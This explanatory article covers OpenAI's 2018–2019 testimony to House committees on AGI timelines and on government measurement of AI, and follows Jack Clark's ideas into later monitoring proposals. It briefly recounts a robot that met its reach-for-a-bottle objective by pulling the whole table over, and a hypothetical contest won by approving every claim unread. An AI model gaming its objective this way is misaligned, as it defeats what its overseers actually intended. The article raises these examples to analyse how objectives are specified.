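# OpenAI's testimony to Congress on AGI and measuring AI progress, 2018–2019, and its echoes in Anthropic's policy requests

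## Three hearings and two OpenAI witnesses

OpenAI, an artificial intelligence (AI) research laboratory in San Francisco, testified to the US Congress several times in 2018 and 2019. Three of the hearings, all in the House of Representatives, covered AI policy in general. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and Jack Clark, who spoke for the laboratory on policy, both urged the federal government to start measuring AI progress. Brockman also told legislators that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive sooner than commonly expected. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Clark later co-founded Anthropic, a competing AI developer, which has since made related requests to government.

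| Date | House body | Title of the hearing | OpenAI witness | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 April 2018 | Subcommittee on Information Technology, Committee on Oversight and Government Reform | Game Changers: Artificial Intelligence Part III, Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy | Jack Clark, Strategy and Communications Director | The role of government in AI |
| 26 June 2018 | Subcommittees on Research and Technology and on Energy, Committee on Science, Space, and Technology | Artificial Intelligence: With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility | Greg Brockman, co-founder and Chief Technology Officer | AGI, and how it differs from AI built for single tasks |
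| 26 June 2019 | Full Committee on Science, Space, and Technology | Artificial Intelligence: Societal and Ethical Implications | Jack Clark, Policy Director | Bias and other failures of AI systems already in use |

Brockman gave the June 2018 testimony on AGI. Clark appeared before House Science exactly a year later, in the same room of the Rayburn building, at a hearing whose title began with the same two words, so the two testimonies are easy to confuse. Clark (2019), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, dealt instead with what he called a relatively narrow subset of AI, the pattern-recognition systems that companies were already selling.

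OpenAI also appeared at other hearings. Brockman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 November 2016 (date from the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing*, 2016). He was already asking for public measurement of AI, one of the three main points in *Statement of Greg Brockman*. On 13 June 2019, two weeks before the House Science hearing, Clark spoke to the House Intelligence Committee about deepfakes, realistic video or audio fabricated by AI.

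### What the committees wanted

Will Hurd of Texas chaired the April 2018 hearing, the last in a series of three. The subcommittee had questioned experts from companies and universities in February and officials from federal agencies in March. The series' central question, set by the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, was what government should do about the problems AI raises for industry. Hurd promised to publish recommendations within weeks. Robin Kelly of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, was more concerned with privacy, hacking and lost jobs.

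Clark shared the panel with three others. Gary Shapiro represented the Consumer Technology Association, a body of 2,200 American companies, and wanted light regulation. Terah Lyons ran the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies had founded with academic and civil-society groups. Ben Buchanan researched cybersecurity at Harvard. When Kelly asked how Congress could get companies to protect personal data better, Buchanan took up Clark's point about measurement and suggested starting with how American firms store and secure that data.

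The June 2018 hearing had a more speculative brief. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Hearing Charter* (2018) lists the difference between narrow and general intelligence and research towards AGI among the topics to be covered. The hearing transcript, the committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), shows that members also had more immediate concerns. Barbara Comstock, who chaired the research subcommittee, mentioned constituents' worries about cybersecurity, privacy and jobs. Randy Weber, who chaired the energy subcommittee, talked about what AI could do for the Department of Energy, whose Summit supercomputer had topped the world rankings the day before. Lamar Smith, the chair of the full committee, compared American spending with China's and Europe's. Comstock and Smith also had a bill to reauthorize the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the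 US agency for measurement and technical standards, and direct it to support AI development.

Brockman was the only witness that day who spoke for an organisation trying to build AGI. Tim Persons was chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress and had published an assessment of AI that March, in a study Clark had taken part in. Fei-Fei Li, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory and was also a chief scientist at Google Cloud, represented AI4ALL, a nonprofit that introduces high-school students from underrepresented groups to AI research. Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon University was also due to testify, but a medical emergency kept him away and the committee had only his written statement. Comstock and Persons had both just said that AGI was decades away, so Brockman's claim about timing went against theirs.

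By June 2019 Democrats controlled the House, and Eddie Bernice Johnson, the senior minority member a year earlier, chaired the Science Committee. She wanted to know how to turn ethical principles into action, and complained that the White House's AI strategy treated ethics as an add-on. Jim Baird, speaking for the Republicans, said the committee would work on bipartisan legislation for a national AI strategy in the coming months. The hearing focused on present harms, as the other witnesses' testimony showed. According to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute at New York University asked Congress to require impact assessments before anyone buys or uses an AI system. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, described tests of an Amazon product that made no errors on white men and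 erred on 31 percent of women of colour. Georgia Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory spoke about AI for cancer registries.

### Spoken and written testimony

A witness before a House committee submits a written statement, which can run to many pages and carry footnotes, then speaks for five minutes and takes questions from members. The committee puts both the statement and the speech in the record, and sometimes adds written answers to questions that members send later.

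A witness's spoken and written testimony can differ. In his five minutes of spoken testimony in April 2018, Clark called for a "measurement moonshot" and pointed to competitions that defence agencies had run. Only his written version, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018), proposed NIST as the lead agency and raised the idea of reviving the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technology until 1995. The witness list in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Game Changers* (2018) gives his job title only as "Director, OpenAI", though Clark gave the full title both aloud and in writing.

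### OpenAI and its Charter

In 2018, OpenAI was a nonprofit with no commercial products. *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* describes its three arms: one to build advanced AI systems, one to make sure those systems do what their operators intend, and one to study the social problems of AGI and inform policymakers. The day before Brockman testified, OpenAI had announced progress with OpenAI Five, a system that plays the team strategy video game Dota 2. The system had reached a semi-professional level by playing 180 years' worth of games against itself every day.

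OpenAI had also just published its Charter, a short statement of principles. The Next Web (2018) reported on it on 10 April, eight days before Clark's testimony. The Charter defines OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, whether OpenAI builds it or helps others to do so. The principles are grouped under four headings. Under "broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promises to use any influence over AGI for everyone's good and to avoid undue concentration of power. "Long-term safety" covers safety research and a pledge about competitive races. Under "technical leadership", OpenAI commits to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities. "Cooperative orientation" means working with other institutions and sharing research that helps society prepare.

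Both witnesses used this document. Clark closed his written statement with it, and Brockman had a copy in front of him at the witness table. But Brockman took legislators through only three of the headings and left out technical leadership. He was describing OpenAI's views on safe and responsible development, which explains the omission. Under the technical leadership heading, OpenAI commits to advancing the same technology that worries it, on the ground that advocacy alone would not be enough.

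In a footnote in June 2019, Clark explained that he could be blunt because OpenAI had no products and so no business that regulation might hurt. He was right about the products, but OpenAI did have a reason to want customers eventually. In March 2019 it had created OpenAI LP, a company under the nonprofit that could take private investment, with returns for the first investors capped at 100 times what they put in. OpenAI said then that it would concentrate on new technology, "not commercial products", and work out later how to produce a return. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit has since become the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the board of a separate company, OpenAI Group.

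### Brockman and Clark

Brockman came to AI from the payments start-up Stripe. He studied at Harvard and then at MIT, but dropped out to join Stripe as a founding engineer. He helped it grow from four people to 250 and became its chief technology officer, the same post he held at OpenAI when he testified. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the transformative potential of artificial general intelligence* (2018), published the day before his House testimony, he learned AI largely from books and from friends who did research.

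Clark was a journalist before he joined OpenAI. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2019), his statement on deepfakes, mentions around eight years of investigative technology reporting. He worked for The Register and Bloomberg. CSET's *Jack Clark*, a profile from the Georgetown University research centre that gave him a fellowship, claims that he was the world's only neural network reporter while at Bloomberg. At OpenAI, he moved from Strategy and Communications Director to Policy Director between the April 2018 hearing and June 2019.

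Alongside that job, Clark helped run the AI Index, a project of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI that gathers and publishes data on AI progress and use. His *About* lists him as a founding member from 2017 to 2024. The Index shaped his requests to Congress and supplied some of his evidence, such as the finding that 4.5 times as many US listings on the job site Indeed asked for AI skills as in 2013. He told the Oversight subcommittee that the work had shown him how much basic data was missing, and that the task was too large for a project like the Index to manage without government. He knew this first-hand, but he was also recommending public money for the kind of work he did himself.

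Anthropic dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. Anthropic (2021) named the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei as chief executive and president. It also listed among the team's earlier research *AI and Compute*, the OpenAI study of computing power that Brockman had cited to Congress. Dario Amodei was the study's first-named author. Clark, another co-founder, became Anthropic's head of policy and sat on the federal government's National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee until 2024. In March 2026 he became Head of Public Benefit, leading the Anthropic Institute, a research unit on the effects and risks of AI.

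### The technical terms

Narrow AI is a system built for one task or a small set of tasks. Comstock's example was a machine that excels at poker but cannot parallel park a car. AGI is at the other end of the scale, and the speakers at the June 2018 hearing defined it somewhat differently. For Comstock it meant intelligent behaviour across a range of cognitive tasks. For Persons it meant intelligence on a par with that of humans, or possibly beyond it. OpenAI's definition is stricter in that AGI must outperform people, not just equal them, but looser in that it must do so only at most economically valuable work, not at everything a mind can do. Two people could therefore disagree about when AGI will arrive simply because they define it differently.

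Brockman preferred to talk of a spectrum. Programmers used to write rules by hand for one problem at a time, and the result could not adapt to another. Most of the AI discussed in these hearings uses neural networks, which are programs made up of many simple numerical units with adjustable connections. To train one to recognize images, researchers show it many labelled pictures, and an algorithm adjusts the connections after mistakes until the network's answers improve, so nobody has to write rules for what a cat looks like. The same method works for speech or translation with different data, which is why Brockman counted it as a step towards generality. The idea is old, and Brockman dated its current form to the 1980s, but computers then could run only tiny networks. In 2012 a team that included Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI with Brockman and others, trained a network large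 enough to beat every other method at categorizing images.

They did so on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare systems. This one was ImageNet, an image-recognition competition that Li and colleagues had launched in 2010. In 2018 both Clark and Brockman told Congress that AI now categorized images correctly about 98 percent of the time, and Brockman compared this with roughly 95 percent for humans. In 2019 Clark explained that the system offers five labels for each picture and succeeds if one of them is right. Under that rule, accuracy rose from 72 percent in 2010 to above 97 percent in 2017. This is still remarkable progress, but being right once in five guesses is much easier than being right on the first. Clark added that performance can drop when a system is shown people or products unlike those in its training data.

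Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. It depends on how many chips a developer uses, how fast they are and how long they run, so it can grow much faster than the speed of any single chip. Both men reported OpenAI's finding that the compute used in the largest training runs had increased 300,000-fold in about six years, and Brockman based his argument that AGI could arrive early largely on that number.

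## What Clark and Brockman meant by measuring AI

OpenAI arrived at the 300,000-fold figure by going through several years of AI research papers and working out how much computing the systems in them had needed. When Comstock asked the June 2018 witnesses how universities and industry could work with government, Brockman brought up this study and said "We need more of that", according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. He and Clark were asking for AI measurement, meaning the regular collection of evidence on what AI systems can do, where people use them and what effects they have. They also wanted AI forecasting, which means estimating future capabilities and effects from measured trends.

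Most of Clark and Brockman's proposals for measuring AI were small, and several built on work that agencies were already doing. Neither witness estimated their cost. In April 2018 Clark used the phrase "measurement moonshot", which suggests one huge programme, but when Hurd asked him what the competition for AI should be, he said he wanted "a whole bunch of them", spread across every part of government. A year later he wrote of "modest investment" in the government's own abilities.

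### Four things to measure

In the testimony, "measurement" covers at least four things. Technical capability is what a system can do on a defined task, such as labelling photographs. Deployment is who uses which systems, and for what. Readiness is whether a system is reliable and safe enough for a particular use, such as diagnosing patients. The fourth is the effect on jobs. Evidence about one is often little help in judging the others. For example, a system can top a benchmark without any hospital using it, and a hospital can buy a system that isn't reliable or safe enough for diagnosing patients.

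In his 2018 written statement, Clark gave four examples of data that the AI Index lacked. Nobody outside the industry knew how fast self-driving cars were improving, because their developers kept performance figures secret. Robotics had no standard environments for testing research and products, which made it hard to compare laboratories' results. There was little state or national information on which AI systems governments and companies had deployed. There was also little coordinated evaluation of whether AI was ready for areas such as healthcare.

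According to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's record of the June 2019 hearing, Tourassi, who worked on medical AI, said the field was full of studies that promised universal benefits after testing a system on a small population at one medical centre. She wanted to know how many populations and states a tool had worked in before she believed in it, and a high benchmark score does not show that kind of readiness.

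In a 2019 footnote, Clark wrote that he and the AI Index's steering committee had spent over two years gathering data on AI deployment and had found it "piecemeal and partial". Often the only way to learn that a company or agency used an AI system was through a vendor's press release, a news report or a leak.

The four gaps have different causes, so one remedy would not close them all. Robotics lacked a shared test because nobody had built one, and government could pay for one. The self-driving data already existed, but the companies would not share it. More money for a measuring agency would not change that unless the companies cooperated or a law required them to. Clark did not ask for such a law in either statement. Whittaker came closer in 2019, when she asked Congress to require public disclosure of AI systems involved in any decisions about consumers.

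### The missing data on jobs

Clark treated employment separately from his four examples. His 2018 statement showed that the available forecasts disagreed on whether the total number of jobs would rise or fall. For 2020, the World Economic Forum expected AI to destroy about 7 million jobs worldwide and create 2 million, a net loss of 5 million. The research firm Gartner expected AI to destroy 1.8 million jobs and create 2.3 million, a net gain of half a million. For 2030, the consultancy McKinsey expected 400 to 800 million jobs to be destroyed and 555 to 890 million to be created. Those ranges allow for anything from a net loss of 245 million jobs to a net gain of 490 million. Clark concluded that AI would cause significant disruption, and the forecasts agree on that point.

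Kelly asked the April 2018 panel how to invest in people who were likely to lose their jobs. According to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform transcript, Clark replied that he could not say what would happen if he put a new industrial robot into a manufacturing region. He had an intuition that some jobs would be lost, but no good economic model for predicting how many. Without such predictions, he said, government could not direct retraining money where it would make a difference.

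Brockman gave much the same answer two months later, when Daniel Lipinski, the senior Democrat on the research subcommittee, asked him about AI's effect on jobs. Brockman said there was not yet enough information to know which jobs would change and when. Persons suggested that the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which already collected employment data for the federal government, could start asking better questions about automation.

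The situation had not improved by June 2019, when Clark told Mikie Sherrill of New Jersey that nobody on the panel could give her a number. With six seconds left, she asked what a study should look at. He suggested how easily technologies still in development could spread through the economy, and what economic effects the automation of image analysis had already had. Even the second subject, which seems easier to study because it concerns past events, would require an economist to know which firms had automated which tasks. Clark had been unable to collect that deployment data.

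### One trend with three starting points

Technical capability should be the easiest of the four to measure because researchers already had benchmarks for it, but the three written statements give different starting points for progress in image recognition.

| Statement | Starting accuracy | Accuracy in 2017 | Average gain per year | Errors per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, April 2018 | About 85% (2012) | About 98% | 2.6 points | From 15 to 2 |
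| Brockman, June 2018 | 75% (2011) | About 98% | 3.8 points | From 25 to 2 |
| Clark, June 2019 | About 72% (2010) | Above 97% | 3.6 points | From 28 to under 3 |

The figures are consistent with one another. If all three describe ImageNet under the same scoring rule, as seems likely, they lie on a single curve that rises slowly from 2010 to 2011, jumps ten points in 2012 with the network that Sutskever's team trained, and then climbs more gently. Brockman started his trend the year before the jump, so it includes the change of method, and he labelled the 2011 figure accordingly. In 2018 Clark started his trend with the network, so it looks slower because it shows only how much neural networks improved afterwards.

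Progress looks slower in percentage points, but few points are left to gain close to 100 percent, so it can make more sense to count mistakes. By that measure, Clark's 2018 figures show errors falling more than sevenfold in five years. Error rates are more sensitive to rounding, though. "About 98 percent" and "above 97 percent" may well be the same result, rounded differently. The difference in accuracy is trivial, but nearly three errors in a hundred is almost half again as many as two.

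The scoring rule matters even more. Clark mentioned the five-label rule only in 2019. The year before, he had told legislators that the system could "correctly identify the objects in an image", and most listeners would have assumed that it had one guess. In a 2019 footnote, Clark supports the claim that machines had overtaken people by citing a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy about competing against a network on ImageNet. The post is evidence of how someone does on that test, but it doesn't show how well people recognize things in ordinary life.

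Some capabilities are not measured as a percentage. For systems that learn by trial and error, Clark suggested looking at the complexity of the environments they could master: simple Atari games in 2013, the board game Go in 2016, and the strategy games StarCraft II and Dota 2 in 2018. Brockman gave a similar sequence but dated Go to 2015. Such a sequence puts the games in order without measuring the gaps between them. Nobody can say whether the step from Go to Dota 2 was larger than the step from Atari to Go, so the trend is hard to project.

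### Competitions, and how to pick a winner

Clark described prize competitions in the most detail. The organizer sets a task, usually releases some data, and fixes a scoring rule. Teams enter their systems, and the results show what the best systems can do. Clark pointed to Department of Defense competitions as examples to follow. The department's research agency, DARPA, had held contests for self-driving cars, and in 2016 it ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in automated attack and defence of computer systems. In 2018 DIUx, a Pentagon unit, released a collection of satellite images called xView and held a competition to analyse them.

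Clark wanted more of these, on robot manufacturing, drone navigation, and the safety and predictability of AI systems. In the hearing he added government waste, veterans' healthcare, and the environmental damage extreme weather might cause. In 2019 he told Roger Marshall of Kansas that companies might want to enter a contest for the least biased system. Brockman also thought government was well placed to set some of the field's goals.

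Competitions also speed up work on whatever they reward. Clark saw this as a benefit and credited DARPA's contests with making the self-driving car industry possible. That is a good reason to hold contests on safety, but less obviously a reason to hold them on everything else, particularly for an organisation whose Charter warns against competitive races. A competition also measures progress only at the time it is held. DARPA had tested self-driving cars in public, but they still came first on Clark's list of missing data because by 2018 companies had taken over and kept their results private.

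Hurd then asked how he would declare a winner. He proposed a test case from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, which sometimes overpays. If fifty teams had protected access to the data and tried to solve this problem, how should the government grade them?

Clark answered with a term from machine learning, the objective function, which expresses a system's goal as a score to be maximised or minimised. "Whatever you optimize the goal of a thing for is what you'll get out", he said, so it is important not to pick the wrong goal. He suggested scoring the teams on how long people take to get through the Medicare system. He could not think of anything too bad that would follow, though he was thinking on the spot. He advised Hurd to measure and analyse the matter before setting the goal.

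Hurd had asked about overpayments, but Clark had proposed a score for speed, and the two goals can conflict. A team could cut the average wait from thirty days to three by approving every claim unread. It would win under Clark's rule, but overpayments would rise sharply. If the score counted only money saved, a system could win by refusing every doubtful claim and leaving patients to appeal. A sensible rule would have to count wrongful payments, wrongful refusals and delays together. Somebody would also have to decide how many days of waiting are worth one wrongful payment, which more data cannot settle because it is a choice about what Medicare is for.

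Clark gave an example of this problem later in the same hearing. He described a robot that OpenAI had trained to reach for a water bottle. The robot learned to pull the whole table towards itself, which met the objective but wasn't what anyone had wanted.

### Which agency should do it

In 2018 several public bodies already did some of this work. Clark named DARPA and its intelligence counterpart, IARPA, which both ran competitions and funded research on particular subjects. NIST was developing standards and ways of assessing systems. The GAO and the Congressional Research Service, which both work for Congress, were studying AI. No single body was responsible for tracking the whole field. Clark proposed long-term funding for measurement and suggested that Congress might make one agency the "pre-eminent measurer" of AI. He wrote that NIST "may be a logical agency" for this.

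By 2019 Clark was more specific about what the agency would do. He wanted it to test AI systems regularly with universities and tell the public what the systems did well, what they did badly and whom they failed. When McNerney, a California Democrat, asked about NIST's role in creating standards, Clark replied that many research groups were already studying bias, and that a government body could bring them together to build sets of tests. Others could use these tests as "loose standards", and the results would give researchers more to work with. Tourassi offered the Department of Energy's national laboratories as a neutral place to hold sensitive data and test algorithms on that data, an arrangement that would suit medical records better than a public benchmark would.

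Clark's more unusual idea was to revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). By his account, it opened in 1972 and produced more than 700 reports before it closed. He praised it as unbiased, bipartisan and driven by science. A revived OTA would explain the evidence to legislators rather than test AI systems the way NIST might. Clark thought the office was a useful template whether or not Congress brought it back.

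Bill Foster of Illinois, a former particle physicist, had been trying to do that. At the June 2018 hearing he complained that the GAO had held a conference of experts on AI but published its report a year later, when their opinions were a little out of date. He said the OTA had given Congress immediate advice on many kinds of technology until it lost its funding in the 1990s. He asked whether any witness believed that Congress had enough technical capacity to deal with AI. Persons started to answer, but Weber, who was chairing, cut in with "I can answer that", and Foster continued.

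At that hearing, McNerney had already wondered whether AI needed its own agency and whether that agency should report to Congress or to the administration. He then asked Brockman whether he had a model of how to measure AI progress. Brockman said that he did, and that no new agency was necessary. He was encouraged by talk of giving NIST a remit, and said that the GAO and DIUx had already made a start. He added that government could also provide standard environments in which universities and companies could test robots, and hold competitions on problems that agencies wanted to solve. The agencies would benefit directly, learn about the field and build ties with industry.

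This is a reasonable answer about institutions, but McNerney had also asked about the measure, and Brockman never named a quantity that an agency should track. He himself relied on training compute, which is what developers put into a system and only indirectly indicates what the system can do. His answer is also slightly at odds with Clark's, because reviving the OTA would have meant setting up an agency that no longer existed, though Clark had only raised it as a question.

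### Bias tests and government purchases

In 2019 Clark added two proposals for systems already on the market. He wanted government to keep testing AI products for harmful failures such as bias, and to develop a "bias test suite" that companies and universities could also use. The suite would contain several datasets covering a diverse range of people and objects, and testers would run the same system on each dataset and compare the error rates.

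An average accuracy score hides differences between groups of speakers. Clark reported that accuracy on one major speech-recognition benchmark had risen from 84 percent in 2011 to 95 percent in 2017, but he also told the committee that voice recognition did extremely badly with heavily accented English. The year before, he had suggested to Hurd's subcommittee that a city planning to use speech recognition on its public information line identify its smallest population groups and test the system on them.

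Even a test suite that reports separate scores for each group may understate a problem. Buolamwini explained that the Amazon product showed some discrepancies when she compared men with women, or lighter skin with darker, but the wide gap between white men and women of colour appeared only when she combined sex and skin colour.

The other addition was Clark's request that federal agencies be more transparent about the AI systems they buy and deploy, so that academics could study the effects. This was his most direct answer to the deployment gap, and Congress could order it without imposing anything on private companies. But it would leave most of the gap open, since it covers neither the states nor private buyers. In April 2018, Buchanan had mentioned one consequential use, the software that American courts used in sentencing. He encouraged Hurd and Clark to find out how widespread such systems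 already were, and complained that their makers often kept the workings secret.

### A weather service for AI

In his 2018 statement, Clark had also wanted agencies to work together to "analyze, measure, and forecast" the aspects of AI that mattered to their own fields and those that constituents often asked their representatives about. He told Gerry Connolly of Virginia that competitions and government measurement could give early warning of dangerous capabilities. Brockman wanted forecasts to cover how quickly progress was accelerating and what might hinder it. He also hoped that government teams working on measurement would start talking to their foreign counterparts, if only to make their methods match.

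In 2019 Clark said the country needed "the equivalent of a publicly funded weather forecasting service" for AI. Like a weather service, it would be permanent and observe continuously, whereas a competition or an expert report happens once. It would cover current problems as well as approaching ones.

The comparison is less helpful on how to make the forecasts. Meteorologists measure agreed quantities such as temperature and pressure, and they find out within days whether their forecasts were right. AI has no single such quantity, as the image-recognition figures show, and a forecast about jobs may take a decade to check. Measuring the weather also doesn't change it, whereas a company that knows which test matters can build its product to pass it.

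Still, some forecasting requires little more than following current research. Anthony Gonzalez of Ohio asked the 2019 panel how federal agencies could make sure that tools existed to detect deepfakes. Clark answered that Congress could have had that conversation two years earlier, based on the research literature, and that government should pay people to read the current literature to see what was coming next.

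## The argument that government should measure AI itself

Brockman called measurement OpenAI's primary recommendation to policymakers, and Clark asked for it in both 2018 and 2019. Neither man set out the whole argument in one place, but their testimony supplies the parts:

1. The rate of AI progress determines which policies the country needs.
2. Government cannot see that rate.
3. It should not depend on interested witnesses to learn it.
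4. Its own measurement would give early warning of dangers and lead to better rules.

Government should therefore measure AI itself. Clark, by then at Anthropic, later made the case at greater length with Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed a permanent public system for tracking what AI can do and how it affects people. The claims about AI progress, government's lack of knowledge about it, and witnesses with a stake in the outcome hold up with some rewording. Most of the problems are in the claim that measurement would provide early warning and lead to better rules.

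### Which policies depend on the rate of progress

In his 2018 statement, Clark wrote that "the rate of progress of AI conditions the environment" in which Congress makes policy. "Conditions" is a better word than the stronger "determines" because many policies do not depend on the rate at all. For example, a city that uses speech recognition on its information line needs to know whether the system understands people with strong accents, however fast AI is progressing.

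Buolamwini made a related point in 2019, when Don Beyer of Virginia asked about machines becoming conscious. According to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, she answered that this worry can distract from badly trained AI. She had already mentioned a study in which pedestrian-tracking systems missed children more often than adults, a flaw the government could order a carmaker to fix without forecasting AI progress.

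The rate matters more for policies that take a long time to prepare. Clark said that researchers invented the techniques behind realistic fake images, audio and video in 2014, and that deepfakes emerged in 2017. If Congress needed two years to write a law on the subject, it would have one by 2016 if it started when the techniques were invented, but not until 2019, after two years of abuse, if it waited for deepfakes to appear. Clark described a similar head start when he told Gonzalez that the research literature would have let Congress discuss deepfakes two years earlier.

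### What government could see

Foster answered his own question about Congress's technical capacity: "it's a huge problem". According to the record of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, he put much of the blame on Congress, which had cut the number and pay of its own staff. He complained that members would do anything to attract top professionals except offer the salaries. Gary Palmer of Alabama had the same worry about federal agencies. He suggested paying for students' degrees in exchange for four or five years of government work, as the armed forces do with future officers.

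Hurd closed the April 2018 hearing by saying that many members of both chambers were unfamiliar with basic things like social media. Facebook's chief executive had testified to Congress a week earlier.

These complaints show that Congress did not see the rate of progress, not that it was unable to. OpenAI had used research papers to calculate the 300,000-fold increase in computing, and an agency with a few capable readers could have done the same. Whittlestone and Clark base their proposal on this fact. They argue that the AI field constantly produces data and measures, and that governments could have followed progress on synthetic media and computer vision long before companies sold the technology. In 2018 government was not looking, which is easier to fix than being unable to look because it requires staff rather than new legal powers.

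But government can only measure progress this way while researchers publish. Brockman told Debbie Lesko of Arizona that most core AI research was public because the field had grown out of a few academic laboratories and kept their habit of sharing results. He added that under its Charter OpenAI expected to keep some things private as systems became more powerful, and that for now each company decided for itself what to share. The more companies withhold, the less government can see. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed.

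### Whether to rely on the witnesses

Clark told Hurd's subcommittee that, however well-meaning he and the other panellists were, the surest way to get a correct view of a subject was "learning about it yourself". In 2019 he told Haley Stevens of Michigan that the existing data on AI came from industry, "which has its own biases". Brockman said that the ethics of AI should not be left solely to people like him. To their credit, both men were advising Congress to trust them less, and Congress can follow that advice whether or not it trusts them.

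Other witnesses were more critical of companies as a source of information about AI. Whittaker said that much of what the public knew about AI came from companies' marketing departments. Buolamwini said that after she co-authored a peer-reviewed paper on errors in an Amazon product, an Amazon vice president made false statements to discredit the research. A company would find it harder to intimidate a federal agency than a graduate student. She asked Congress to fund research free of conflicts of interest, and to deal with a computer-fraud law that makes some kinds of bias research a crime.

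A government agency that measured AI would have its own interests. Baird told the 2019 hearing that the United States must remain the leader in AI, and an agency that answers to people who think so has a reason to report good news about American products. Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 proposal contains the same conflict, because it asks governments to test products for harm but also to use the results to find commercial strengths and stimulate business. An office that does both may hesitate to publish results that would embarrass a promising national company.

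They would let universities and private groups do some of the technical work, as long as government sets the aims and keeps the core data and tools. They argue that government's involvement makes the results more likely to fit the decisions officials have to make, and helps civil servants learn how the technology works. They also argue that a mandated government function may outlast a project at a think tank or company, though the fate of the OTA, a government body, suggests that this advantage is smaller than it sounds.

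Congress therefore needs at least one source whose interests differ from the companies'. If a government tester publishes its methods, a university can repeat the tests and catch an agency that is being too lenient.

### What Whittlestone and Clark would monitor

Whittlestone and Clark define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty. Monitoring means repeating the measurement over time so that officials notice changes. They apply both terms to systems in use and to capabilities still in development.

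For systems in use, their main example is face recognition. In 2018 Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit showing that commercial systems worked less well for some genders and skin types than for others. In 2019 NIST tested more than a hundred systems, also found significant differences between demographic groups, and published 1,200 additional pages of technical analysis. These audits were occasional, and Whittlestone and Clark want continuous testing. Companies keep updating their products, so a system that passes one test may fail a later one. Public and private testing can also help each other. Gender Shades, for example, built on a dataset and a method that NIST had developed earlier.

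To track new capabilities, officials would count research papers, follow benchmark scores and record what goes into building the systems. In computer vision, for example, companies had gone from training on millions of images to billions. Together, these figures can guide spending. A field with fast-rising scores but few researchers may merit more money. If a field produces many papers but its scores stay flat, researchers may be stuck on a problem that needs more targeted funding.

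Where no good measure exists, government would pay to develop one. It might commission recordings of regional accents to test speech recognition, or a shared way of testing robots. Whittlestone and Clark write that robots are hard to compare because physical surroundings vary between laboratories, experiments are expensive, and the hardware breaks.

One objection is that governments can already get information by convening experts. The paper accepts that this can be the best method when little is known or a field has just changed rapidly, but argues that officials often need continuous monitoring to notice when to convene them. To protect privacy, governments would run commercial face-recognition systems on existing datasets rather than collect new photographs of citizens.

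Whittlestone and Clark worry most that a government will set up a "measurement body" that produces the wrong information and has no connection to decision-makers. They therefore suggest small pilot projects, each for officials with a specific problem. One would record cases of harm from AI across a country. Another would examine which people AI datasets leave out and pay to fill the gaps.

They also predict that if governments do nothing, companies will deploy harmful products that officials lack the tools to address, surprises will lead to hurried laws, and industry will fund measurement that suits its commercial interests. All of this is plausible, but they predict only "some version" of these outcomes "over the coming years". They give no date or quantity, which is odd in a paper about measurement and means nobody could ever show that the predictions had failed.

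### Early warning, and who acts on it

In April 2018 Connolly read out a warning from a report OpenAI had co-written that AI would make cyberattacks more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace, and asked, "So how worried should we be?" According to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, Clark replied that AI would improve defences as well, and that it was not yet clear whether attackers or defenders would gain more. He therefore wanted competitions and government measurement as "a kind of early warning system". An agency would tell people if an AI capability was about to cause something really bad, in time to regulate before the harm occurred.

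This is a good answer to Connolly, because evidence can settle whether attack or defence is improving faster. Whittlestone and Clark later suggested tracking this, and putting more money into defence if research on attacks surged.

Deepfakes show that a warning can have little effect. Hurd mentioned fabricated video clips when he opened the April 2018 hearing, and Clark's written statement described the technology and asked what would happen if someone used it on a politician. Fourteen months later, although Congress already had this information, Gonzalez was still asking a different committee how federal agencies could make sure that detection tools existed. A warning system needs an agreed threshold for raising the alarm and someone responsible for responding, and Clark had proposed neither for AI. *The Closing Window* partly addresses the threshold. It says governments need to know when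 to restrict development, and that this should happen before systems can automate AI research. It also says that work on modelling the threats is at an early stage.

Early warnings are also harder to get right than the deepfake example suggests, because Clark chose that example after the fact. Suppose an agency follows 100 lines of research, five of which will cause serious trouble. It warns about four of those five and about one in ten of the harmless ones. That makes four correct warnings and nine or ten false ones, so about 70 percent of its warnings are false. The agency could still be useful if a warning led only to a closer look, because a false one would then do little harm. If warnings led to bans, false ones would do much more harm, and legislators would soon stop listening.

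Clark gave his best reply to these doubts in 2019, when Beyer asked him about a future in which AI runs the rest of people's lives. Clark said that AI systems would become more capable and people would give them more autonomy, so government should start now to build institutions that could cope with them. Measuring today's systems would give officials practice. The argument allows for poor forecasts at first, as long as the institution survives long enough to improve.

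### When a benchmark becomes a target

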